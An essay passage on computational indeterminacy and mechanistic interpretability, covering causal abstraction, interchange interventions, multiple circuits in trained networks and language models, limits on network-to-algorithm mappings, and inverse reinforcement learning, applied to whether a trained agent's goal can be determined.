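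Some functions stay the same when the labels "true" and "false" are swapped. NOT is one, because it turns true into false and false into true. These functions are called self-dual. Of the 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> functions that take *n* true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output, 2<sup>2<sup>*n*−1</sup></sup> are self-dual. That is four of the 16 functions with two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of those with five. Fresco and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that only small, uninteresting systems are indeterminate. Their answer works, although the calculation gives equal weight to every function, including the many that no engineer or animal would ever need.

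For a network that performs a task, the more important limit on relabelling comes from its inputs and outputs. Relabelling turns AND into OR only if the labels change on the inputs and outputs as well. If a robot in the corridor has a motor that turns its wheels one way above 4 volts and the other way below, we can't freely regroup or relabel its commands. We can relabel the inner states more freely, but doing so often leaves the goal unchanged. For example, a quantity that rises as the coin gets nearer can be read as closeness or, with the scale reversed, as distance, and an agent that maximizes closeness also minimizes distance.

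### Proposed cures and their costs

Hemmo and Shenker call this surplus of minds the many-minds problem. Shagrir's *Can a brain possess two minds* treats the problem as an objection to the claim that computation is enough for a mind. For example, the extra minds would be deluded about their surroundings and have no influence on what the body does. To avoid them, a theory needs a way to pick out one computation.

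Shagrir and Mark Sprevak propose that content, meaning what a system's states represent, determines which computation the system performs. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines one gate controlling a robot arm in two set-ups. In the first, high voltage represents pressure on the arm's grasping surface, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side, so OR explains the movement. In the second, low voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides, so AND explains it. The gate is the same in both set-ups, so something outside it must make the difference, and Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent does so.

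The philosopher Frances Egan, whose theory Shagrir is criticizing, thinks that causes are enough to determine what the gate computes. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she says that the set-ups differ in the voltages that reach the gate, and that the gate's causal organization determines how it responds to them. On her view, talk of what the voltages represent is a convenient gloss on these facts. She seems right that an engineer could predict every movement of the arm from the wiring alone. But the relevant wiring lies partly outside the gate, so her answer still implies that a component's computation depends on more than the component itself. Appealing to content is also problematic, because philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent anything.

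Mechanists try to identify a system's computation without appealing to content. Gualtiero Piccinini looks to how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as the motor attached to a gate. Shagrir objects that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system, motor included, and some mechanists have responded by bringing in the wider environment. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, appeals only to the physical structure of the device. Fresco and colleagues point out a drawback of this stricter view: an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions, as do two electrical ones that work at 0–10 and 50–100 volts. Fresco and Miłkowski's *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) rejects Dewhurst's view and makes computation depend on context. Dimitri Coelho Mollo instead chooses the most detailed grouping, so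 Shagrir's gate computes a three-valued function. This yields a single answer, but whether the gate computes AND or OR is then not a question about its computation.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that the environment cannot settle which computation a system performs, because the environment is also a physical system whose states can be grouped in many ways. A measuring device may respond to one property of a computer electrically and to another through gravity. Choosing between these properties of the computer requires choosing between two properties of the device, and adding a second device raises the same problem. They stop the regress by adopting the identity theory that Putnam had attacked, on which one physical property of an observer's brain is the observer's experience. This identity singles out one grouping. Their solution is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that computation makes a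 mind, because on their view the physical property makes the mind, and creatures made of different stuff can share a mental state only if they share that property.

Their regress is less of a problem for the everyday question of what a robot is after, because only some physical properties are relevant to that question. Someone who asks it is asking about the robot's movements. The motor's response to voltage is relevant because it produces those movements, unlike the motor's gravitational pull.

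Relativists about computation hold that a gate computes a function relative to a labelling scheme, a stated way of grouping and naming its physical states. Each scheme gives a single answer, so a gate can compute AND under one scheme and OR under another without contradiction, just as the same pile can be counted as one deck or 52 cards. This works well for gates because an engineer can state the scheme and then proceed with the explanation. Applied to goals, the view would mean that a network pursues one goal relative to one scheme and a different goal relative to another. If neither scheme is better, the relativist has accepted that the network's goal is indeterminate, while describing that indeterminacy more clearly.

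In practice, scientists often find reasons to prefer one description. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir's *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* compares the problem to the ordinary one of choosing between theories that fit the same evidence. Fresco and colleagues give the example of a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Its cell body can count as adding or, if the incoming signals are logarithms, as multiplying, so researchers have to choose by looking at neighbouring structures. This evidence helps only if something about those structures favours one description. Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir's *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, a short book that Cambridge University Press announced for online publication on 27 July 2026, is about cases where nothing favours one description over another. The publisher's summary lists artificial intelligence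 among the fields that such cases may affect.

### When content has to come first

Researchers who look for a goal inside a network usually start with its computation and infer content from it. They hope to identify the algorithm, find the quantity that it searches for ways to increase, and conclude that this quantity is the network's goal. The definition of a mesa-objective follows the same order. But if Shagrir and Sprevak are right, what a system computes depends on what its states represent, so it would be circular to use the computation to establish what those states represent or what the goal is about.

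A defender of the semantic view can try to avoid the circularity by starting with contents that involve no goal. In the corridor, sensors connect certain inputs to the positions of the agent and the coin, and motors connect the outputs to movement. These connections may establish what the inputs and outputs represent, and therefore which function the network computes. But they give no reason to prefer program A to table C, because the two are fully equivalent. Chalmers's test of separate parts may decide between them if the network passes it for only one. If it passes for both, the defender has to say what the inner states represent. Saying, for instance, that one of them stands for the agent's distance from the coin after a move to the left already comes close to saying what the agent is trying to reduce.

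*From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) argues that content can make a causal difference even if computation is insensitive to it. The argument relies on the fact that one physical state can realize several formal structures. If the argument succeeds, a network's goal could help explain what the network does, but the goal's content would still have to come from something other than the computation, such as the network's training or its past interactions with coins.

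## Counting the algorithms that fit a small trained network

Shagrir designed his gate to fit two descriptions. Nobody designs a trained network that way, so only experiments can show whether trained networks also run several algorithms. Such experiments need a testable definition of implementation, and researchers usually use causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues defend.

### Swapping one internal state

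Causal abstraction treats the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides a rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. The mapping assigns a group of the network's units to each variable of the algorithm and specifies which activity in the group counts as which value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

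τ(Run(*N*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*A*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that the mapping covers. Here *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network after the intervention, and *A*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> is the algorithm after the corresponding one. "Run" gives the values of all the variables at the end of the computation, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

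Geiger and colleagues work through this for the task with two pairs of objects, using inputs of 0 or 1. In the algorithm, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the verdicts on the two pairs, with 1 for a match, and the output is "yes" if *B*<sub>1</sub> equals *B*<sub>2</sub>. They also construct a small network by hand. Its first layer has two units for each pair. For inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, their activities are max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>), so both are zero when the pair matches. If *p* is the summed activity of the units for the first pair and *q* is the sum for the second, the network outputs

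max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)),

and zero counts as "yes". The mapping assigns *B*<sub>1</sub> to the first two units and gives it the value 1 when their activities are equal.

An interchange intervention tests this mapping with two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match and the algorithm and the network both answer "yes". Let the source be 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair differs, so *B*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and its two units have activities 1 and 0. We then rerun the base, but set *B*<sub>1</sub> and its two units to the values they had on the source. The algorithm compares 0 with 1 and answers "no". In the network, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the output is 0.01, which also means "no".

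Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two models agree:

IIA = (1/|*I*|<sup>2</sup>) Σ<sub>*b*,*s*</sub> [*A*(*b*, *s*) = *N*(*b*, *s*)].

*I* is the set of inputs, *A*(*b*, *s*) and *N*(*b*, *s*) are the two outputs on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. With 16 inputs there are 256 tests, and the mapping above passes them all. If we map *B*<sub>1</sub> to the first unit alone, only 176 tests pass, an IIA of 69 per cent, because that unit is zero both when the pair matches and when the pair is 0, 1.

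### Every explanation of one network

A perfect IIA shows that one mapping works, but not how many others would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, which has two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, learned exclusive OR (XOR). XOR has only four possible inputs, and all of them occurred in training. Any two algorithms for XOR give the same output on every input, so only the network's internals could provide evidence for one over another.

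The researchers searched in two ways. The first started with circuits, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They ran every circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then read each surviving circuit layer by layer, looking for a dividing line between high and low activity that made each unit behave like a logic gate applied to the units before it. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

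The second route started with algorithms. The researchers wrote XOR as a formula with intermediate steps, tried assigning those steps to different groups of units, and kept the mappings with perfect IIA. They counted only minimal mappings, leaving out variants that included another perfect mapping. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

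### Different algorithms or different places

The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. These two kinds of incompatibility have very different consequences for goals. If a network calculates the distance to a coin in two places, two researchers who each find a different one don't contradict each other.

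*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists the mappings in full for a second XOR network. The researchers tested 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for four of them, 12 mappings in all. The first formula is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and the second is "not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]". Swapping "true" and "false" in both intermediate steps turns one into the other, and their mappings use the same units, so they differ only by relabelling, like the two readings of the two-level gate. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other. They work out XOR and then combine the result with "A or B", which never changes the answer in normal running. The remaining differences are in location, such as whether the first or the third unit of the first layer stands for "A or B". If we ignore relabelling and location, the 12 mappings contain two algorithms, one of which is a longer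 version of the other.

The numbers were similar for other networks in the study. In one set of experiments on single gates, the average network had 2.7 algorithms with perfect mappings and about ten mappings in total. Much of the variety found through the algorithm-first route therefore comes from where the algorithms are located in the network.

The first route found far more explanations, partly because trained units, like Shagrir's gate, can have three levels of activity. One circuit in the second XOR network has 24 readings. They differ on a unit whose activity depends on the network's inputs as follows:

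| Inputs | Unit's activity | Line at 0.777 | Line at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | low | 0 | 0 |
| Both false | medium | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | high | 1 | 1 |

With the lower line, the unit detects that the inputs are not both true, and with the higher line, it already computes XOR. Shagrir had to design this kind of functional indeterminacy, but here training produced it without anyone intending it.

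Many of the other readings differ less than their number suggests. With the lower line, for example, the unit counts either as an OR gate applied to two earlier units or as a copy of the first. These gates would differ only if the first unit were off and the second on, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could create that combination, but the circuit-first route checks units only on ordinary inputs, so its large totals come from a more lenient test than IIA.

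The results support step 1 of the argument from many algorithms, though the number of distinct algorithms is smaller than the headline count. They provide no evidence for step 2, because none of these formulas contains a goal.

### Why the smallest explanation does not win

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that preferring the sparsest explanation, the one that uses the fewest parts of the network, did not single out one of the rivals in its experiments. It also questions whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

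*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives a case in which a preference for simplicity cannot work. A network copies its input *X* into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. The two circuits are the same size, and exchanging *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

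An intervention settles this case. If *X* is 0 and we set *A* to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only *B* would output 0. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*. The circuit with both units fits both results, and it is the correct account of how the network works. The circuits tied earlier because the evidence we had then underdetermined the choice between them.

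This remedy has limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways in a large network, and that incompatible explanations can have equally high IIA. The XOR networks illustrate the second problem, since every mapping counted in the algorithm-first route had already passed all its interchange tests.

### Wider networks and language models

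Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different widths. As the width grew from two units per layer to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

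When networks three units wide learned several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no statistically significant change after that. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for duplicates. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so having several does not depend on training.

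The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. Its last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least that many. The test shows that many circuits can still work when a network is trained on realistic images. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, so the test doesn't show what happens as networks grow. A large language model is far wider than these networks and trained on far more tasks, and the trends for width and number of tasks move the number of working circuits in opposite directions.

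Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether more than one performs the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They searched for one subnetwork that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. The researchers also found a subnetwork of just three connections, and they could exclude any one of the three and still find other subnetworks that worked. However, the standard for success was low, since a subnetwork only had to give the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence.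 Different sets of connections may also do this by the same method.

Some of the variety between circuits is measurement noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran popular circuit-search methods on 100 resampled versions of each dataset for GPT-2 and two small Llama models from Meta. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections found in either. But the circuits disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of inputs, so they can hardly be counted as many correct explanations of it. Méloux and colleagues note that this instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit, but doesn't prove it.

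Different circuits do not necessarily carry out different algorithms, so this must be tested separately. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a repeated sequence. After A B C D and later A B C, the model should produce D. Circuits found with common words had different connections from those found with rare words. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups preserved at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also gave no sign of different computations. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the methods told the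 rules apart.

These copying circuits differ only in location, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Whether a model has alternative circuits may also depend on how strongly it prefers its answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons in a small language model and tested all 4,096 subsets. Replacing a subset's activity often changed the final answer to the intermediate one, here from Scar to Simba. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this, compared with 4 of the 13 cases where it strongly preferred the right answer. Yavuz calls the pattern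 exploratory because he chose the cut-off between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. The subsets also show only where an intervention works, and he does not claim to have recovered the algorithm that connects them.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If one network fits many algorithms, comparing two networks by naming an algorithm for each is unreliable. Sun and Toneva (2026) instead compare whole families of networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can then test whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is.

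The test first makes variants of each network by changing only parts that do not affect how it does the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal activity into another's. Two networks score close to 1 if each resembles the other at least as closely as it resembles its own variants, and 0 if each network's own variants are always closer.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known algorithms, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were. On the task with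 John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

These results show that "the same algorithm" can be a useful notion even if nobody can say which algorithm a network runs, but they don't show that each network runs only one, because two networks could share several. The test also depends on which level of description the researcher chooses and which kind of transformation they allow. To make the variants, a researcher must already know which parts of a network matter for the task. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits from earlier studies for GPT-2 and Pythia.

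A similar comparison might help distinguish programs A and C in the corridor, which behave the same wherever the coin is placed. A researcher could build networks that run each program and check which of them a trained network resembles. A close match with only one would be evidence for that program, provided there is a good reason to compare the networks using linear transformations rather than more flexible ones.

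## Which mappings from network to algorithm should count

Sun and Toneva compared networks using only linear transformations. Anyone who matches a network to an algorithm must also choose which mappings to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on the mappings, a network implements every algorithm for the task it solves.

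### Why some mapping always works

The theorem concerns mappings that recode each layer's activity, one to one, as a new list of numbers of the same length. An interchange intervention then swaps the number assigned to a variable and translates the result back into activity before the network finishes. The theorem guarantees a mapping under which every such swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts, given five assumptions:

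1. The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
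5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets the second assumption with probability 1 if its weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The five-cell corridor shows how the proof works. Suppose a network always walks to the coin and has a layer of two units. We number the 20 inputs and choose a mapping that recodes the layer's activity for each input as its number written twice, so input 7 becomes (7, 7). The first number stands for one of program A's variables, the distance from the coin after a move to the left, which we can work out from the input's number. The second number is a spare. Swapping the first number from input 12 into a run on input 7 gives (12,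 7). This pair never occurs in normal running, so the mapping may translate it back into any unused pattern of activity. We pick one that makes the network output the command A would give with the left-hand distance from input 12 and everything else from input 7. Only 20 of the 400 possible pairs occur normally, and we fill in the other 380 in the same way. There are always enough unused patterns because infinitely many produce each command.

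This recipe doesn't depend on how the network finds its answer. Whoever builds the mapping has already run the algorithm on every combination and written the results into the translation. The recipe works equally well for any other algorithm that gives the right commands on the 20 inputs. It also satisfies Chalmers's demand for separate parts, because each variable has its own number.

### High scores from untrained networks

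The proof shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one can be found, Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on the task with two pairs of objects. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. They tested three algorithms. The first computes a verdict on each pair and then compares the verdicts. The second computes only the verdict on the first pair and does the rest in one step. The third stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step.

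They also used three kinds of mapping. An identity mapping assigns each variable to particular units. A linear mapping rotates the space of activity first, so that a variable can correspond to a weighted combination of units. A non-linear mapping is a reversible neural network that can also bend and fold the space.

Identity mappings generally did worst. With linear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the verdicts are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear mappings, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

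The third algorithm stayed near 50 per cent, the score for guessing, under every mapping. Follow-up tests traced this to the mapping's limited capacity, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. The non-linear mapping scored over 99 per cent on its training examples when there were only 1,000, but never exceeded 55 per cent on them when there were 1.28 million. The network had kept the information about the first object, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same activity, but it had pushed inputs with the same two verdicts very close together. Among the raw inputs, the smallest distance between two with different verdicts was about twice the smallest distance between two with the same verdicts. By the third layer, this ratio had risen to about 45. A limit on what a mapping can compute may therefore exclude some algorithms in practice, even though the theorem excludes none.

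The most flexible mappings also fitted untrained networks. On a network with random weights, their accuracy for the two-verdict algorithm exceeded 80 per cent. The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights on a name-completion task like the one with John and Mary. The algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Non-linear mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training. The mappings still fitted them, but less well than before training.

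These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they do not establish implementation in the strict sense. Swapping a value from an input into a run on the same input leaves the network's answer unchanged, so a network that answers wrongly must fail some of these tests. Sutter and colleagues accept that an algorithm for a task cannot be an abstraction of a network that fails the task. The measured accuracy can still reach 100 per cent because a random sample of pairs from a large set almost never matches an input with itself. The untrained models show that a high IIA means little when the mapping is very flexible. They give no reason to think that a model with random weights contains a procedure for choosing names.

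A further experiment had a known right answer. The task involved three pairs of objects. If *p*, *q* and *r* stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the network had to compute

(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*),

which always has the same value as

*q* and (*p* or *r*).

The researchers trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second formula. Linear mappings from that layer fitted the formula each network was trained on perfectly. They fitted the other formula with an accuracy of about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. Non-linear mappings fitted both formulas to both networks almost perfectly, so they did not show which formula's values each network had been trained to hold.

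### Allowing only linear mappings

That experiment is a good argument for linear mappings. We can also expect them to work because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so it can use a linearly encoded variable directly. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to reveal the two-verdict algorithm in a network trained on the task with two pairs. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear mapping's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to complete the names, while an eight-layer non-linear mapping scored nearly 100 per cent throughout.

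*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of linear mappings. It develops Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be similar. For networks with two common types of unit, it proves that minimal solutions to the same hard tasks are related by linear mappings. This supports linear comparisons between two networks, as in Sun and Toneva's test, but it is weaker support for linear mappings from a network to an algorithm. Trained networks are also seldom minimal. For example, the wide networks that Méloux and colleagues searched had plenty of spare capacity.

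Some networks encode information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although such models arrange some concepts in shapes more complex than a line, such as a circle for the days of the week. A rule that allows only linear mappings will miss any variable that a model encodes non-linearly.

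Linear mappings can also find variables that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The unit records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear mapping can still make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb.

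Suppose the added unit's activity, *g*, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let *n* be the activity that controls the verb, which is "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. We recode the pair (*g*, *n*) as (*g*, *w*), where *w* = *n* − 2*g*. For "the man", *w* is −1 + 2 = 1. If we swap in *g* = 1 from "the woman" and keep *w* fixed, translating back gives *n* = *w* + 2*g* = 3, and the model continues "the man" with "are". The swap changes the verb only because the mapping makes *n* depend on *g* when *w* is fixed.

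*Parasite Features* proves that a linear mapping can do this whenever one direction of activity separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone can do it. The researchers then found such variables in real models, using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. One was a link from gender to verb number in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Another, in Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, looked much more believable and seemed to be the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64, the units add to 11, so a 1 carries and the answer is 91. In 18 + 11 nothing carries, so swapping that state into the first sum should give 81. The mapping achieved this with high accuracy, although rotations alone had failed to find the carry in an earlier benchmark.

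However, deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The model therefore seemed to depend very little on the supposed carry, even though the carry could change the answer. This is strong evidence but not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model may also still encode a carry non-linearly somewhere else. Deletion is still a useful addition to the swap test because it checks whether the network depends on what the mapping identifies.

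### Penalizing complex mappings

A more flexible rule would allow any mapping but penalize complex ones. The Pythia results suggest that this could work. Before training, a good fit to the name-completion algorithm required a mapping with several layers, but by the end of training, when the model had learned the task, a single non-linear layer was enough.

Sutter and colleagues object that there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. If a two-layer mapping scores 90 per cent and an eight-layer mapping scores 99 per cent, we have to decide how much to penalize the extra layers. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the information needed to describe the probe,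 but they never agreed on a solution.

The objection has less force when one algorithm fits at least as well as its rival under a simpler mapping. In the experiment with three pairs, the formula each network had learned to use fitted perfectly under a linear mapping, while its rival needed a non-linear one to do as well. Any penalty for complexity would therefore favour the right formula. The size of the penalty becomes important when a network encodes its real variables non-linearly and a rival algorithm fits fairly well under a simple mapping.

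### Requiring success on new inputs

The mapping in the proof is a list compiled from known inputs, so we have no reason to expect it to work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues checked this on the largest Pythia model by fitting a mapping to sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with entirely different names. The mapping failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model a non-linear mapping still scored perfectly and a linear one scored fairly high. The test separated a model that could do the task from one that could not, without excluding non-linear encodings in advance.

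A weaker version of the test, which uses unseen examples from the same source as the training examples, is not enough. In the experiment with three pairs, non-linear mappings still fitted the wrong formula on such examples. The experiment with names made a real change to the inputs, but it compared a trained model with an untrained one, not two algorithms for the same trained model. It therefore leaves open whether new inputs would single out one of those algorithms.

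### Cheap implementation, demanding explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the generous definition of implementation. They defend this definition with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part of the circuit computes the verdict on the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part holds the verdict on the second pair, but we can recover it from the first verdict and the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when those two agree. Under this recoding, the circuit implements the two-verdict algorithm, but some interventions become awkward. Changing the first verdict while leaving the second alone requires rewiring the part that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

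Many people will feel that this circuit doesn't really use the two-verdict algorithm. One reason, given in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), is that agreement under matching interventions does not establish where in the system each variable is represented. Geiger and colleagues offer another reason. They think the feeling is about explanation, and that implementation alone explains little. If the circuit only ever faced the inputs already tested, they think no further explanation would be needed, since anyone who knows the algorithm would know exactly how to control the circuit. But researchers usually want an explanation to cover unfamiliar inputs and further training too.

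Their example is a child who learns the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, that algorithm describes her ability poorly, however well it fitted the original trials. Similar predictions have worked for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite results by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear mappings and used them to predict how models would answer altered versions of a task. In one task, models decided whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

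This account explains why linear mappings are often useful without making linearity part of the definition. If linear mappings help to predict behaviour in one kind of network but not another, the account can restrict mappings differently for each kind. Its weakness is that explanation depends on what someone wants to explain. Two researchers with different inputs in mind could prefer different algorithms for the same network, and both could be right. Their disagreement is harmless when the algorithms predict different outputs, because a test will show which prediction is correct, but no such test is possible when the algorithms predict the same outputs everywhere.

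### Which rival goals remain

The theorem has narrower implications for goals than "any algorithm fits any network" suggests. It assumes that the network solves the task, so all the algorithms it covers give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and differ only in their inner steps. Someone could apply it to the corridor's four training inputs alone, where program B, which always goes right, agrees with A, and conclude that the network implements both, but that result would hold only for those inputs. We may not know what a model will do in a new situation, but the theorem doesn't show that its behavior there is indeterminate.

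The theorem does support the view that a network can implement several fully equivalent algorithms. Program C, the table of 20 answers, has no intermediate variables, so every network that gives the right commands implements it under any mapping. Such a network may or may not also search. To find out, we have to test whether it implements A under a reasonably simple mapping that works on new inputs, and whether the network depends on the variables found. If it passes, it compares distances to the coin, even though it also matches a table.

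Restrictions on mappings cannot settle every case. Program D calculates the same two distances as A, searches for the move that would leave the agent *farther* from the coin, and then outputs the opposite move. D gives the same command as A on all 20 inputs, yet its objective seems to be to get away from the coin under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-objective. If a network implements A, and an internal state records the chosen move just before the network outputs it, the mappings for A and D differ only in that D's labels this state "left" where A's labels it "right". The two mappings are equally linear and simple, they work equally well on new inputs, and deleting the state would do the same damage under either label. Any reason to say that the network seeks the coin must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the fact that it is pointless to search for a move and then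 always reverse it.

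## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Program D always walks to the coin, just as program A does, so nobody watching it in the corridor would guess that it searches for the move away from the coin. People usually judge what others want by how they act, and researchers have developed a mathematical version of this practice called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximizes.

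In its simplest form, inferring a goal from behaviour cannot succeed, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows its whole policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every state, the agent's action leads to at least as much total reward as taking any other action once and then following the policy again. Any constant reward, including zero in every state, qualifies because all actions then lead to the same total. Constant rewards therefore fit an agent that walks to the coin as well as one that walks away from it.

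Rewards that fit any behaviour don't predict what the agent will do, which is a good reason to look for a better explanation. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a heuristic. It gives the observer a way to choose a reward, but a wide margin is no evidence that the agent has that reward.

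### Payments that cancel out

Some rewards look very different and still call for exactly the same moves. Let *s* be the state before a move and *s*′ the state after it. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the state that ends the episode. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the reward changes from *R*(*s*, *s*′) to

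*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

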